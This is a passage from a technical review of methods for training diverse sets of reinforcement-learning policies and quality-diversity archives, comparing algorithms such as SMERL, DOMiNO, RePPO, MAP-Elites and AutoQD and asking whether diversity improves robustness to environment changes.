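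All the methods in this comparison used DOMiNO's repulsive reward, so "SMERL" here means its on-off threshold without its discriminator. The results show that the threshold is harder to tune with that reward, but they don't show that the original SMERL produces worse sets. Zahavy and colleagues report that SMERL performed about as well as DOMiNO in changed environments once they raised its diversity weight from 0.5 to 1. They had chosen 0.5 because it gave the best balance of return and diversity in the *unchanged* environment.

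Kumar and colleagues tuned SMERL differently, by training one agent for each combination of settings and testing it on HalfCheetah-Goal with an obstacle of height 0.2. This uses information about a changed environment, which someone preparing for an unknown change would not have. The best settings were the smallest ε they tried (0.1 of the baseline return, from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and the largest α (10, from 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10), so better values may lie outside those ranges.

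For a plain sum of the task and DIAYN rewards, the same procedure selected a diversity weight of 0.5, one twentieth of SMERL's. The smaller weight is plausible because a plain sum keeps the diversity bonus even when it damages task performance, whereas SMERL's threshold removes it.

### Repulsion without a threshold

A newer method always keeps the task reward at full strength. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by its return f and a behaviour descriptor b, a short vector such as the share of time each foot touches the ground. They start from the objective

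S = Σᵢ fᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how far the repulsion reaches. The second term penalises pairs of policies that are both good and alike. Two identical policies with returns of 100 incur a penalty of 100. If their descriptors are a distance ℓ apart, the penalty is 37, and at 2ℓ it is about 2.

Following this objective exactly can train a policy to do worse. The objective weights improvements in policy k's return by

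1 − ½ Σᵢ≠ₖ √(fᵢ/fₖ) · exp(−‖bₖ − bᵢ‖² / ℓ²)

If three equally good policies behave exactly like policy k, the weight on the task is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so a lower return increases the objective. Hedayatian, Shah and their co-authors found that negative weights led to degenerate behaviour from which policies could not easily recover. Their algorithm, RePPO, therefore fixes this weight at 1 and limits the strength of the repulsion.

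On four simulated robots with 32 policies each, repulsion lowered the average return compared with independent training, most visibly for HalfCheetah, but the best policy in each set stayed close to the best independently trained one. This matters for robustness because only one policy is deployed at a time, but the others must also be good enough to be worth selecting. RePPO has no near-optimality threshold to ensure this. Before measuring the sets, Hedayatian and colleagues discarded policies whose return was below 10% of the best, or 25% for one robot, which is much looser than DOMiNO's usual 90%.

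Diversity can also improve the best policy. In the Atari game Seaquest, every independently trained policy kept its submarine near the sea floor. RePPO used depth as part of the descriptor, and in four of five runs its best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored all the independently trained ones. The main experiments measured return and diversity in the training environments, so they don't show whether RePPO's sets of policies are robust to changes in the environment.

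### Choosing the threshold

The threshold determines which alternatives can enter the set. In the three-route forest, setting ε to one tenth of the size of the best return gives a threshold of −11, which admits routes A and B but not C. Raising ε to 4 admits C, but it also admits detours from route A, which may fill up a small set.

A strict threshold on training return can exclude a policy that would perform well after the environment changes. The HalfCheetah-Goal skill with the worst training return, −133.1, was the best of the five under a force of magnitude 500.

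Lowering the threshold usually increases diversity because more policies qualify, but Zahavy and colleagues found exceptions when the simulated walker had to walk. They suggest this may be because walking at half the normal performance is less stable, which leaves fewer distinct ways to do it. The threshold also depends on the estimate of the best return. If the baseline trained poorly, a threshold of 90% of its return may admit policies far below 90% of the best achievable return.

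### Choosing the number of skills

The useful number of skills depends on how many different behaviours pass the threshold. If only routes A and B qualify in the forest, at least three of five skills must be near-copies or failures. Adding skills also makes it harder to keep them apart. When Zahavy and colleagues used the Van der Waals reward without the constraint, sets of ten skills could reach large target distances without losing return, but larger sets could not.

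Each additional skill also uses part of the training budget. RePPO's 32 robot policies shared about 2.05 billion simulation steps, or about 64 million each.

### Choosing what counts as different

An algorithm can only diversify behavior in ways that its features or discriminator can detect. If a fallen tree might block a path, the features should include position, because skills that differ only in posture will not help the agent get around it. If a leg might fail, the features should include how much the robot uses each leg.

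DIAYN's discriminator normally receives the whole state, but Eysenbach et al. show how to restrict it to chosen features. For a simulated four-legged robot that had to visit a series of waypoints, they gave the discriminator only the robot's centre of mass. The skills then differed in where the robot went, and performance on the task improved.

Learned features can replace hand-picked ones. Zahavy and colleagues trained one group of agents to be diverse in joint positions and velocities, and another to be diverse in features learned by the agent's own network. The first group scored 1.21 on the joint measure and 2.14 on the learned measure, while the second scored 1.01 and 2.35. Each group scored higher than the other on the measure it was trained for, but both were diverse by either measure.

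Different features may suit different diversity rewards. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) divided the state of a four-legged robot into parts and chose a diversity reward for each. DIAYN worked better for bounded quantities such as orientation. For position on the ground, which is unbounded, they used METRA, which rewards movement in a direction z within a learned feature space. They trained without a task reward, but added a reward for stable posture and penalties for high joint torques and speeds to make the skills safe on a real robot. Other skill sets for physical robots may need similar rewards and penalties, because an unusual movement can meet the return threshold in simulation and still damage the hardware.

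Hedayatian and colleagues show how a poor choice of features can produce superficial variety. They trained five versions of a language model to solve mathematics problems, using features such as the share of code and the amount of formatting as descriptors. Each version developed a recognisable style and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy, but they differed mostly in how they presented solutions rather than in how they solved the problems.

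### Training together or one at a time

SMERL, DOMiNO and RePPO train all their skills together. Zahavy and colleagues argue that this uses experience more efficiently, because the algorithm solves one problem instead of a new one for each policy. The disadvantage is that each skill's diversity reward depends on the other skills, which are also changing.

Sequential training avoids this moving target because the earlier agents no longer change while a new one trains. Fuchs and colleagues' method, RAID, trains one hockey agent, records its usual shot type and position, and then trains a new agent. The new agent gets no reward for using the same shot type within 2 metres of a recorded position. Runs of ten rounds found both strategies from ordinary training and eight others. Six strategies from the first use of RAID matched weaknesses that human testers had already found in the goalie.

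Fuchs and colleagues argue that game testers can understand RAID's 2-metre radius more easily than DOMiNO's fraction of the best return. But the radius, like DOMiNO's target distance ℓ₀, controls how different the strategies are, while the fraction controls how good they must be. RAID's only quality requirement is that a strategy must score at least 10% of the time to enter the list. Training is also slow. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one computer, and 30 rounds took 48 hours.

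Rietz and Stork (2023), in *Diversity for Contingency*, restrict actions instead of withholding reward. They train the first policy normally. In every state, each later policy may choose only actions that all earlier policies are unlikely to take. Within these limits, each policy maximises the task reward together with SAC's usual incentive for randomness, so there is no separate novelty reward to balance against the task.

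Applying the rule in every state can be too strict. Two good routes through a forest may share a bridge, and a policy that must avoid the usual action on the bridge may be unable to cross. The rule also sets no minimum return for later policies. Rietz and Stork demonstrate the method in only one simple navigation environment, so its performance on harder tasks remains unknown.

### Finding the alternatives in the first place

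Training must find different solutions before a diversity reward can keep them apart. SAC encourages random actions, but in Rietz and Stork's navigation task it found only small variations on the shortest path.

*Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) found a similar problem with DOMiNO. The researchers trained ten skills for moving a rod through a maze of cylinders with a robot arm. DOMiNO solved the task but found only a few of the possible paths. They argue that starting the policies with random network parameters rarely leads to enough different behaviours. Training then settles on a few easily found solutions, and the diversity reward mostly produces variations on them. Adding random noise to the actions helped only partly.

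The method first searches over whole movements instead of network parameters. It describes each movement as a spline, a smooth curve determined by a few control points. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies the control points and favours movements that earn a high return and differ from the others. This is much easier than searching over a neural network's parameters because there are far fewer numbers to adjust.

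A fixed movement cannot respond to unexpected events, so the second stage trains policies that choose actions based on the current state. It uses DOMiNO's diversity reward and constraint. Half of each training batch comes from the movements found earlier and half from new experience. The policies found almost all the paths through the maze. In a second task, the four learned skills pushed a cube off a table in four different directions. Without the first stage, some skills pushed in overlapping directions and differed only in details such as the cube's final orientation.

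The diversity reward was still necessary in the second stage. When Braun and colleagues trained policies on the same varied movements but rewarded only task performance, the policies became less diverse, although their returns were slightly higher. Returns with the full method varied considerably across the five training runs, and the extra stage adds settings to tune.

An agent that cannot explore must learn alternative policies from existing data. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. The method gives more weight to actions that led to better results than expected, so it looks for diversity among successful trajectories rather than all trajectories. If every recorded trip through the forest follows the same path, the method has no examples of other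 paths to learn from.

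## Building a large archive by evolutionary search

Quality-diversity search is a kind of evolutionary search that looks for the best policy for each type of behaviour, not just the best policy overall. It can produce thousands of policies instead of a handful, and it stores them in an archive where each cell holds one policy for one type of behaviour. Cully and colleagues' map of gaits for a six-legged robot was an early example.

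### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites is the most widely used quality-diversity method. An engineer chooses a behaviour descriptor and divides its possible values into cells. The search begins with random policies and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick stored policies at random, each with the same chance, and copy them.
2. Mutate the copies by making small random changes to their parameters.
3. Run each new policy in the training environment to measure its return and its descriptor.
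4. Place it in the cell that matches its descriptor if that cell is empty or holds a policy with a lower return. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose the descriptor for a two-legged robot is the share of time each foot touches the ground, and each share can be low (under half) or high. That makes four cells. The archive holds three policies, and one iteration copies and mutates all of them:

| Left foot | Right foot | Stored return | New policy | Return kept |
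|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 40 | None | 40 |
| Low | High | 75 | 80, from the policy with 40 | 80 |
| High | Low | Empty | 35, from the policy with 90 | 35 |
| High | High | 90 | 85, from the policy with 75 | 90 |

The new policy with a return of 80 descends from one of the weakest in the archive. Mediocre policies often lead to better ones, which is one reason to keep them.

Researchers usually measure an archive by its coverage, maximum return and QD score. Coverage, the number of filled cells, rises here from three to four. The maximum return stays at 90. The QD score, the sum of all stored returns, rises from 205 to 245.

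MAP-Elites has no near-optimality threshold. In this example, a threshold at 90% of the best return would be 81 and would exclude three of the four policies. MAP-Elites keeps the policy with a return of 35 because it is the best one found that relies mainly on the left foot. If the right leg fails, that policy might be the best one available, or it might be useless.

The descriptor has to be short because a regular grid's cell count grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten divisions per dimension, a two-dimensional grid has 100 cells and an eight-dimensional grid has 100 million.

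### Adding policy gradients

Random mutation is a slow way to improve a neural network. A policy network with two hidden layers of 256 units has more than 65,000 parameters between those layers alone, and few random changes to them will help.

PGA-MAP-Elites uses the experience from every evaluation to choose better changes to the policies. It stores the states, actions and rewards in a shared memory and trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return that follows an action in a given state. In each iteration, it mutates half of the copied policies at random and changes the other half by following the critic's gradient, which shifts their actions towards higher predicted returns. All the new policies then compete for cells under the usual rule.

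The gradient is based only on return, so variety still comes from the random mutations and the cells. Even so, combining gradients with mutation can explore better than mutation alone. In *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022) tested both methods on a four-legged robot that had to get around a three-walled trap. MAP-Elites soon stopped filling new cells, while PGA-MAP-Elites eventually filled nearly all of them.

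### Learning the descriptor

AURORA replaces the hand-chosen descriptor with a learned one. It trains an autoencoder, in which one network compresses each policy's trajectory to a few numbers and another reconstructs the trajectory from them. Those numbers become the descriptor. As the search finds new behaviour, AURORA retrains the autoencoder, recalculates every stored policy's descriptor and reorganises the archive. The archive has no fixed grid because retraining changes what the descriptor means.

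An autoencoder learns to reconstruct states, and the features that help most with reconstruction may not be the ones that best distinguish behaviours. *AutoQD* instead derives a descriptor from the policy's occupancy measure, which DOMiNO also summarises with features. In a fully observable environment, the occupancy measure identifies the policy under standard assumptions. The method works as follows:

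1. Run the policy five times. Convert each state-action pair x into 100 random Fourier features, each proportional to cos(w · x + b). The method draws the values of w and b at random before the search and then keeps them fixed.
2. Average each feature over the runs, with later steps counted for less. The 100 averages are the policy's embedding.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, to the policies in the archive. Policies with higher returns get more weight. The positions along the top four directions form the descriptor.
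4. Rescale each direction so that the middle 90% of policies lie between −1 and 1, which lets the grid keep fixed limits.

The cosines capture differences that a plain average misses. Suppose one policy holds a joint at an angle of 0, while another switches it between −1 and 1 radian. Both average 0, but with w = 1 and b = 0, the average cosine is 1 for the first policy and 0.54 for the second.

With many such features, the distance between two embeddings approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that, with the kernel used here, is zero only if the distributions are identical. *AutoQD* includes a proof that the probability of an approximation error above any given size falls exponentially as the numbers of runs and features increase.

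The method recalculates the descriptor five times during its 500-iteration search. Its search algorithm, CMA-MAE, draws policies from several probability distributions and shifts each distribution towards the policies that improve the archive most, instead of using random mutations as MAP-Elites does.

*AutoQD* used hand-designed descriptors to score the archives in tests on six simulated robots. AutoQD had the highest QD score on all six, even against a search that used those same descriptors. On Ant, it scored 3.61 million, compared with 1.83 million for that search. Its weakness was the quality of individual policies. On HalfCheetah, many of them slid slowly along the ground, and the average return was 903, compared with 2,526 for the search with hand-designed descriptors. Giving better policies more weight in step 3 made no significant difference in a separate test on a two-legged walker.

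The choice of search algorithm can matter as much as the descriptor. On another two-legged robot, the best policy CMA-MAE found with hand-designed descriptors had a return of about 7, while AutoQD's best reached 239. PGA-MAP-Elites reached 332 with the same descriptors as CMA-MAE.

### Evolution compared with reinforcement learning

Chalumeau and colleagues compared eight methods on seven simulated tasks. The four evolutionary methods were MAP-Elites, AURORA and a version of each that uses policy gradients. The other four combined the task reward with a diversity reward, either by adding the two or by using SMERL's threshold. The diversity reward came from DIAYN or from DADS, which rewards next states that are easy to predict from the skill. Each method trained for two hours on one graphics processor, with five random seeds per task.

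All the archives had 1,024 cells. The reinforcement-learning methods trained only five skills, because they become unstable with many more. To fill an archive for them, the researchers also stored versions of the skills from throughout training. These are the median results for two of the running tasks:

| Method | Ant: maximum return | Ant: QD score | HalfCheetah: maximum return | HalfCheetah: QD score |
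|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMERL with DIAYN | 1,710 | 62,000 | 1,890 | 792,000 |
| SMERL with DADS | 1,610 | 83,000 | 1,920 | 751,000 |
| Task reward plus DIAYN | 1,340 | 129,000 | 2,130 | 1,680,000 |
| Task reward plus DADS | 1,240 | 288,000 | 1,890 | 831,000 |
| MAP-Elites | 425 | 908,000 | 1,230 | 3,050,000 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | 1,450 | 919,000 | 1,750 | 2,980,000 |
| AURORA | 505 | 582,000 | 1,210 | 2,450,000 |
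| PGA-AURORA | 1,440 | 733,000 | 1,470 | 2,390,000 |

An evolutionary method had the highest QD score on each of the seven tasks. A reinforcement-learning method had the highest maximum return on four tasks, PGA-MAP-Elites had the highest on two, and several methods tied on the seventh. One of the four was a maze, where the reinforcement-learning methods all learned to jump over a wall that the designers had expected the robot to walk around.

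An archive can have a high QD score without having good policies. On Ant, MAP-Elites' QD score was about 15 times SMERL's, although its best policy had only a quarter of the return of SMERL's best. Chalumeau and colleagues add a constant to every return so that filling a cell always raises the score. Even if all 1,024 cells were full, MAP-Elites' score on Ant would average 887 per cell, more than twice the return of its best policy. The constant must therefore account for more than half of the score, so here the score measures coverage more than quality.

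Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge that the QD scores favor MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites, which searched for diversity in the same descriptors used to compute the scores. To reduce this bias, they set the reinforcement-learning methods to diversify the robot's position on tasks where position was the descriptor. They could not do the same on the running tasks, because the descriptor there, the share of time a foot touches the ground, depends on the whole episode, while the diversity rewards use individual states. The bias does not affect AURORA and PGA-AURORA, which learned their own descriptors and still had much higher QD scores than the reinforcement-learning methods on Ant and HalfCheetah.

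The methods trained for the same amount of time but used very different numbers of simulation steps. On average, MAP-Elites took about 1.6 billion, PGA-MAP-Elites 180 million and SMERL with DIAYN 10 million. The comparison is fair for someone with a fast simulator, but MAP-Elites would be impractical on a physical robot, where every step takes real time.

The evolutionary approach also appeared to need less tuning. Chalumeau and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with a method that trains on the sum of the task reward and the DADS reward, running each with nine combinations of settings on four tasks. MAP-Elites had the higher median QD score on all four, and on Ant its worst result beat the other method's best. The researchers did not test the other six methods this way. Their further tests, in changed environments, measure robustness more directly than these training scores do.

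### Why lucky policies stay in the archive

MAP-Elites normally evaluates each policy once. If the result is partly random, a policy can win a cell by luck and keep it, because the search never tests it again.

Suppose random variation gives measured returns a standard deviation of 10, and the search tests 1,000 policies in one cell, all with a true expected return of 60. The highest measured return will be about 92 on average. A policy with a true expected return of 80 has only about an 11% chance of beating that in its single evaluation. Each replacement tends to raise the recorded return, so later policies are even less likely to beat it.

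Luck can also put a policy in the wrong cell. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, give the example of a sensor error that makes a four-legged gait look like a three-legged one. If no real three-legged gait is as fast, the misplaced gait keeps the cell. The archive then appears to contain a gait for a robot with a broken leg but doesn't, and this coverage gap can go unnoticed until a leg fails. An inflated return can also widen the selection gap if the selection rule relies on stored returns.

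To measure how much lucky results had distorted the archive, Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, ran every stored policy another 512 times and used the median results to place the policies in a new "corrected" archive. On a two-legged walker with random starting positions and speeds, MAP-Elites' corrected QD score was lower than that of a search that generated policies entirely at random. MAP-Elites had repeatedly tested small variations on the same policies, which gave them many chances to get a lucky result.

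Erratic policies and their near-copies can also occupy several cells, because their descriptors vary between runs. An archive that looks full may therefore contain only a few distinct behaviours. Stable descriptors reduce this problem, although returns can still be noisy. In *AutoQD*, the learned descriptors usually varied far less between runs than hand-designed ones or AURORA's, and using two runs per policy instead of ten lowered the QD score by only about 2%.

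### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to run every new policy several times and use the average. The extra runs leave fewer for finding new policies. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, allowed 16,384 evaluations in each iteration. The table shows how several methods would divide that budget with 2,048 stored policies:

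| Method | Evaluations of stored policies | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 0 | 16,384 |
| 32 runs per new policy | 0 | 512 |
| Archive-sampling | 2,048 | 14,336 |
| Extract-MAP-Elites | 4,096 | 12,288 |
| Deep-Grid | 0 | 16,384 |

Averaging can also block progress. Early gaits often work only some of the time, but their descendants may become reliable. Averaging tends to reject these gaits, whereas plain MAP-Elites keeps one after a single good run. Flageat and Cully found that averaging did no better than plain MAP-Elites on Ant and did worse with the smallest budget.

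Archive-sampling, which they introduced, admits new policies to the archive after one run but retests every stored policy in each iteration. It then updates each policy's average results and moves the policy to another cell if necessary. Each cell also keeps several reserve policies, so it doesn't become empty when its best policy moves. On Ant, this method and a variant that gives new policies more runs as the search goes on clearly beat all the other methods. However, archive-sampling cannot work if the archive holds more policies than the evaluation budget allows it to retest.

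Deep-Grid needs no repeated evaluations. It keeps several policies in each cell and lets any new policy replace one of them, even if the new one has a lower return. Policies that scored well by luck therefore don't last, while policies that behave consistently tend to have descendants that land in the same cell and gradually fill it. Deep-Grid gave the best results on three of Flageat and Cully's four tasks but performed poorly on Ant, the hardest. The replacement rule can also remove the best policies.

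*Extract-QD Framework* introduces Extract-MAP-Elites, which uses a quarter of each iteration's evaluations to retest stored policies. It removes these policies from the archive, combines their new results with the old ones and makes them compete with new policies for a place. Each cell holds up to eight policies, and the best are most likely to be retested. Because the number of retests is fixed, the method also works with large archives. It matched or beat the best earlier method on every standard task in the comparison. The same approach greatly improved PGA-MAP-Elites on noisy tasks without increasing the total number of evaluations.

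Another option is to repair the archive after the search. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, introduce ARIA, which tests many slightly altered versions of each policy and moves the policy's parameters towards the better ones. It ranks versions that land in the intended cell above those that miss it, then ranks the first group by return and the second by closeness to the cell's centre. ARIA then fills empty cells by adapting policies from neighbouring ones. It improved the quality and coverage of the archives by at least 50%, but it needs about ten times as many evaluations as the other methods.

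Repeated testing gives a better estimate of a policy's performance, but someone still has to decide how much inconsistency to accept. A robot may fall more often with a fast gait than with a slow one. Flageat and colleagues let the user specify how much return to give up for a given gain in consistency. Suppose the user will give up to 10 units of return to reduce the standard deviation of the descriptor by at least 0.1. A policy with a return of 92 and a standard deviation of 0.15 would then replace one with a return of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.30. On a walker and a six-legged robot, methods that used such preferences produced better corrected archives than earlier methods of the same type, except in one case where the archives were about equally good.

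Methods that use fewer evaluations can still estimate consistency poorly. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (Flageat, Grillotti and Cully, 2023) introduced eight simple tasks that isolate different effects of noise. The 2024 study used two of these tasks, in which every policy had the same return and only consistency mattered. On them, the versions of archive-sampling chose slightly less consistent policies than the methods that ran every new policy 32 times.

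Consistency in this sense also differs from robustness. A consistent policy behaves the same way on every run in the training environment, but perhaps only because the floor there always has the same friction.

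## Checking that the set holds real alternatives

A set of policies can score high on diversity in the training environment and still fail as a whole when the environment changes. The policies may differ only in ways that don't matter for the change. They may share one network, so an error in it affects them all. They may rely on the same misleading cue, or each may be fragile in its own way.

### Measuring diversity

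The QD score is the sum of the returns stored in an archive's cells. It combines quality with variety, but it depends heavily on the number of policies, since ten policies can fill at most ten cells, however different they are. *AutoQD* placed each method's policies for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, in the same hand-designed grid. SMERL's ten policies filled about 9 cells, while AutoQD's archive filled about 332.

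The Vendi score allows a fairer comparison between sets of different sizes. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define it as the effective number of different items in a collection. For n policies, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical policies and 0 for wholly different ones.
2. Put the similarity of every pair of policies in an n-by-n matrix K, and divide every entry by n.
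3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. With a valid similarity function, they are never negative and always add up to 1.
4. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), counting 0 log 0 as 0.

If two policies are identical, every entry of K/2 is 0.5. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so the score is exp(0) = 1. If the policies are completely different, K/2 has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2. If their similarity is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75.

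*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) applied the score to sets of eight skills, measuring similarity by the overlap between their trajectories. Random skills scored 2.6, and skills trained to be distinguishable scored 7.6.

The score depends on the similarity function. Suppose two skills cross the forest by the same route with different gaits. Together they score 2 if the function compares only gaits and 1 if it compares only routes. Both skills fail if a tree falls on the route, and only the score based on routes reflects that risk.

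Another measure uses the discriminator from skill discovery. In *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration*, Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) calculate the effective number of skills as 2 to the power of the average DIAYN-style reward in bits. If a discriminator recognises five equally likely skills with a confidence of 0.9, the effective number is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of more skills is not obvious, so they also tested whether the skills were useful. In a grid world with four rooms, their exploration bonus roughly tripled the number of skills, and the larger sets reached more of the possible goals. But the rooms were the same as in training, so the test does not measure robustness to a changed layout.

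A discriminator can also overstate diversity. *DGPO* (2022) does not use the discriminator's output as a diversity score because a neural network can overfit and learn to separate strategies that look alike.

### Differences that do not help

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) show in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* that a diversity measure can reward the wrong differences. In a 5-by-5 grid, they compared two paths that zigzag along the diagonal with one that follows the edge. An action-based measure gave a distance of 0.5 between the two diagonal paths, but only 0.125 between a diagonal path and the edge path. A Wasserstein distance between the visited cells gave 5.7 and 11.3 for the same pairs, which matches the intuition that the edge path differs most from the others.

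In their second example, from a football game, a player who stands idle far from the ball can take random actions without affecting the attack. A measure based on actions can still give a high diversity score to two policies that differ only in those actions. If the defence learned to stop that attack, both policies would fail.

Which distance matters depends on the size of the change. A single blocked cell might stop only one of the diagonal paths, so even a nearby alternative could help. A wide obstacle in the middle of the grid would block both, leaving only the edge path.

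Policies can also take very different routes and still share a weakness. SMERL's skills differ only in the input z to a single network. If that network handles a faulty sensor reading badly, every skill may make the same mistake. Policies with separate networks don't share weights, but training in the same environment can still give them the same weakness. Ten agents trained separately on Pong could all learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and an ambiguous training reward could lead them all to pursue the same wrong goal.

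Policies can fail in the same changed environment for different reasons. On a slippery floor, one gait may fail because it takes long steps, and another because it pushes off with one foot.

### Diversity and robustness on BipedalWalker

*AutoQD* directly tests whether diverse sets hold up better when the environment changes. The researchers changed BipedalWalker's friction and body mass and measured how well the best policy from each method performed. The table's friction and mass scores are areas under the curve of return against the size of the change, so higher is better. The diversity scores and training returns are averages over three training seeds.

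| Method | Vendi score | Mean training return | Best training return | Friction score | Mass score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 12.17 | −33 | 239 | 1,430 | 296 |
| AURORA, final state only | 2.88 | −48 | 254 | 1,309 | 261 |
| AURORA, whole trajectory | 3.36 | −9 | 251 | 1,226 | 272 |
| DvD-ES | 1.06 | 182 | 196 | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 5.54 | −51 | 191 | 496 | 71 |
| Hand-designed descriptors | 1.57 | 2 | 7 | 30 | 13 |

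AutoQD, which builds its archive around a learned descriptor, had both the most diverse set and the highest scores after the changes. Among the other methods, a more diverse set did not always score higher. DvD-ES evolves a small population for both return and diversity, but its ten policies were so similar that their Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct policies, was barely above one. Its score under changed friction was still 2.4 times that of SMERL, which also had ten policies and a much higher Vendi score.

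The training returns may explain this. DvD-ES's average policy was almost as good as its best, so nearly all of its policies could walk. SMERL's average return was below zero, so many of its policies did the task badly, and doing it badly in different ways also raises the Vendi score. *AutoQD* also reports a measure that accounts for quality, the Vendi score multiplied by the average training return after that return is rescaled to between 0 and 1. SMERL still scored higher, with 2.11 against 1.03 for DvD-ES.

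DvD-ES's result under changed mass shows the risk of a set of near-identical policies. DvD-ES came close to the AURORA archives when friction changed, but scored less than half as much as either archive when mass changed. The way of walking its policies shared apparently tolerated changes in friction much better than changes in mass, and the set contained few alternatives.

Across the six methods, the best training return predicted robustness better than diversity did. Its Spearman rank correlation with the friction score (1 if two rankings agree, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for the Vendi score. But six methods are too few to establish a general rule, and AutoQD beat both AURORA archives after the changes despite a slightly lower best training return, as one would expect if its extra diversity helped.

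AutoQD's lead over the next-best method was only about 9% for both friction and mass, and three training seeds cannot establish such a small difference. If the two methods were equally good, all three AutoQD runs would beat all three runs of the other method by chance 1 time in 20. The friction and mass scores have no error margins. The shaded bands on the underlying curves show variation across 32 evaluation seeds, which indicates how precisely the researchers measured the trained policies, not how much the results would vary if they trained new ones.

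Three seeds make a large gap, such as the one between DvD-ES and SMERL, more credible, but a single bad run could still matter. The standard error of SMERL's best training return was 46. A single environment can show that a higher Vendi score doesn't guarantee more robustness, but not how often the two go together.

These are also best-in-set results, which assume that someone can identify the best policy after each change. This favors large archives, which are more likely to contain a policy that works. The researchers found that AutoQD's policies had a lower average return than DvD-ES's after the changes, but that a few did exceptionally well, and they require only that of a diverse population.

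That is enough to close the coverage gap, but it makes selection harder. If 10 of 300 policies still work after a change, testing five at random will miss all ten about 84% of the time. With DvD-ES, a randomly chosen policy may be nearly as good as the best one.

### Skills that fail in new surroundings

Two papers from 2026 examine skills that cover the training environment well but depend on its particular details. Both train skills without a task reward, then keep them fixed and usually train a second policy, called a controller, to choose among them every few steps.

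*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* shows that METRA's skills depend on absolute position. The researchers trained skills from a fixed starting position, then moved the start and found that the same z produced different paths. Yet a skill for walking forwards needs only the robot's joint positions as input, not its location on the map.

Their remedy, part of a method called GenDa, is an information bottleneck that removes this unnecessary context:

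1. Learn features φ(s) that mainly capture where the agent is in its surroundings, as METRA does.
2. Train an encoder to produce a second summary of the state, ℓ, which a decoder combines with φ(s) to reconstruct the full state.
3. Penalise ℓ for repeating information already in φ(s), so that it keeps mostly what φ(s) leaves out, such as the robot's posture.
4. Give the skill policy only ℓ and z, instead of the full state.

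The table shows the share of episodes in which a controller guided each simulated robot to a random goal, averaged over four seeds:

| Robot | Method | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | METRA | 52% | 4% |
| Humanoid | GenDa | 83% | 68% |
| Four-legged | METRA | 81% | 4% |
| Four-legged | GenDa | 78% | 35% |

METRA's performance probably collapsed because the controller had no reliable skills to choose from. Lack of practice does not explain the collapse, since the controllers for the random-start task also trained with random starts. GenDa did much better than METRA on the four-legged robot but still lost more than half of its success rate.

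GenDa also changes how the agent learns from old experience, so comparing it with METRA does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck. A separate test isolated it by removing the bottleneck. The four-legged robot's skills still covered a large area in training but did poorly from random starts. The researchers also trained a version that used camera images, with and without the bottleneck, and then changed the background. Coverage in training was about the same with the bottleneck (331 units) as without it (335), so it did not predict the difference on new backgrounds. With the bottleneck, the agent kept 81% of its coverage on plain coloured backgrounds and 62% on backgrounds with colour gradients, compared with 41% and 23% without it.

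*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) studies skills that fail when the walls of a maze move. It compares its method with HILP, which learns skills from recorded movements through a single maze. HILP rewards each skill for moving in one direction in a learned space where distance reflects travel time. Because travel times depend on the walls, a skill can end up tied to the turns of that maze instead of being a movement that works anywhere.

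Their remedy is based on bisimulation, the idea of treating two situations as equivalent if they behave in the same way. It works in four stages:

1. Learn to group pairs of states and goals that call for similar actions. Going one cell east is then much the same task anywhere in the maze.
2. Use these groups to build a space in which similar actions produce movement in similar directions.
3. Learn a summary of each state that depends on how actions change it. Two distant places get similar summaries if the same actions have the same effects there.
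4. Train each skill to move in one direction in the space from stage 2, using only the summary from stage 3 as its view of the state.

The researchers trained the skills in one maze and tested them in three new ones, with five seeds for each. A controller trained in the new maze reached the goal in 83% of attempts on average when it used the new method's skills, compared with 52% for HILP's skills and 44% for those of OPAL, which learns skills by imitating recorded behaviour. But OPAL did better in a large maze, with 98% against the new method's 79%, and HILP did better in another, with 93% against 52%.

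Without further training, the agent had to plan a route using 50,000 sample states from each new maze. The new method averaged a 52% success rate, compared with 7% for HILP. A simpler goal-reaching method did better with a moving point but much worse with a four-legged robot.

Tests in the training environment can be misleading. In a large maze with the four-legged robot, HILP succeeded in 72% of attempts on new tasks in the original layout, and the new method in 66%. In new layouts, HILP succeeded in 45% and the new method in 84%. Neither half of the new method worked well alone in new layouts. Changing only the space gave a success rate of 25%, and changing only the skills' view of the state gave 0%.

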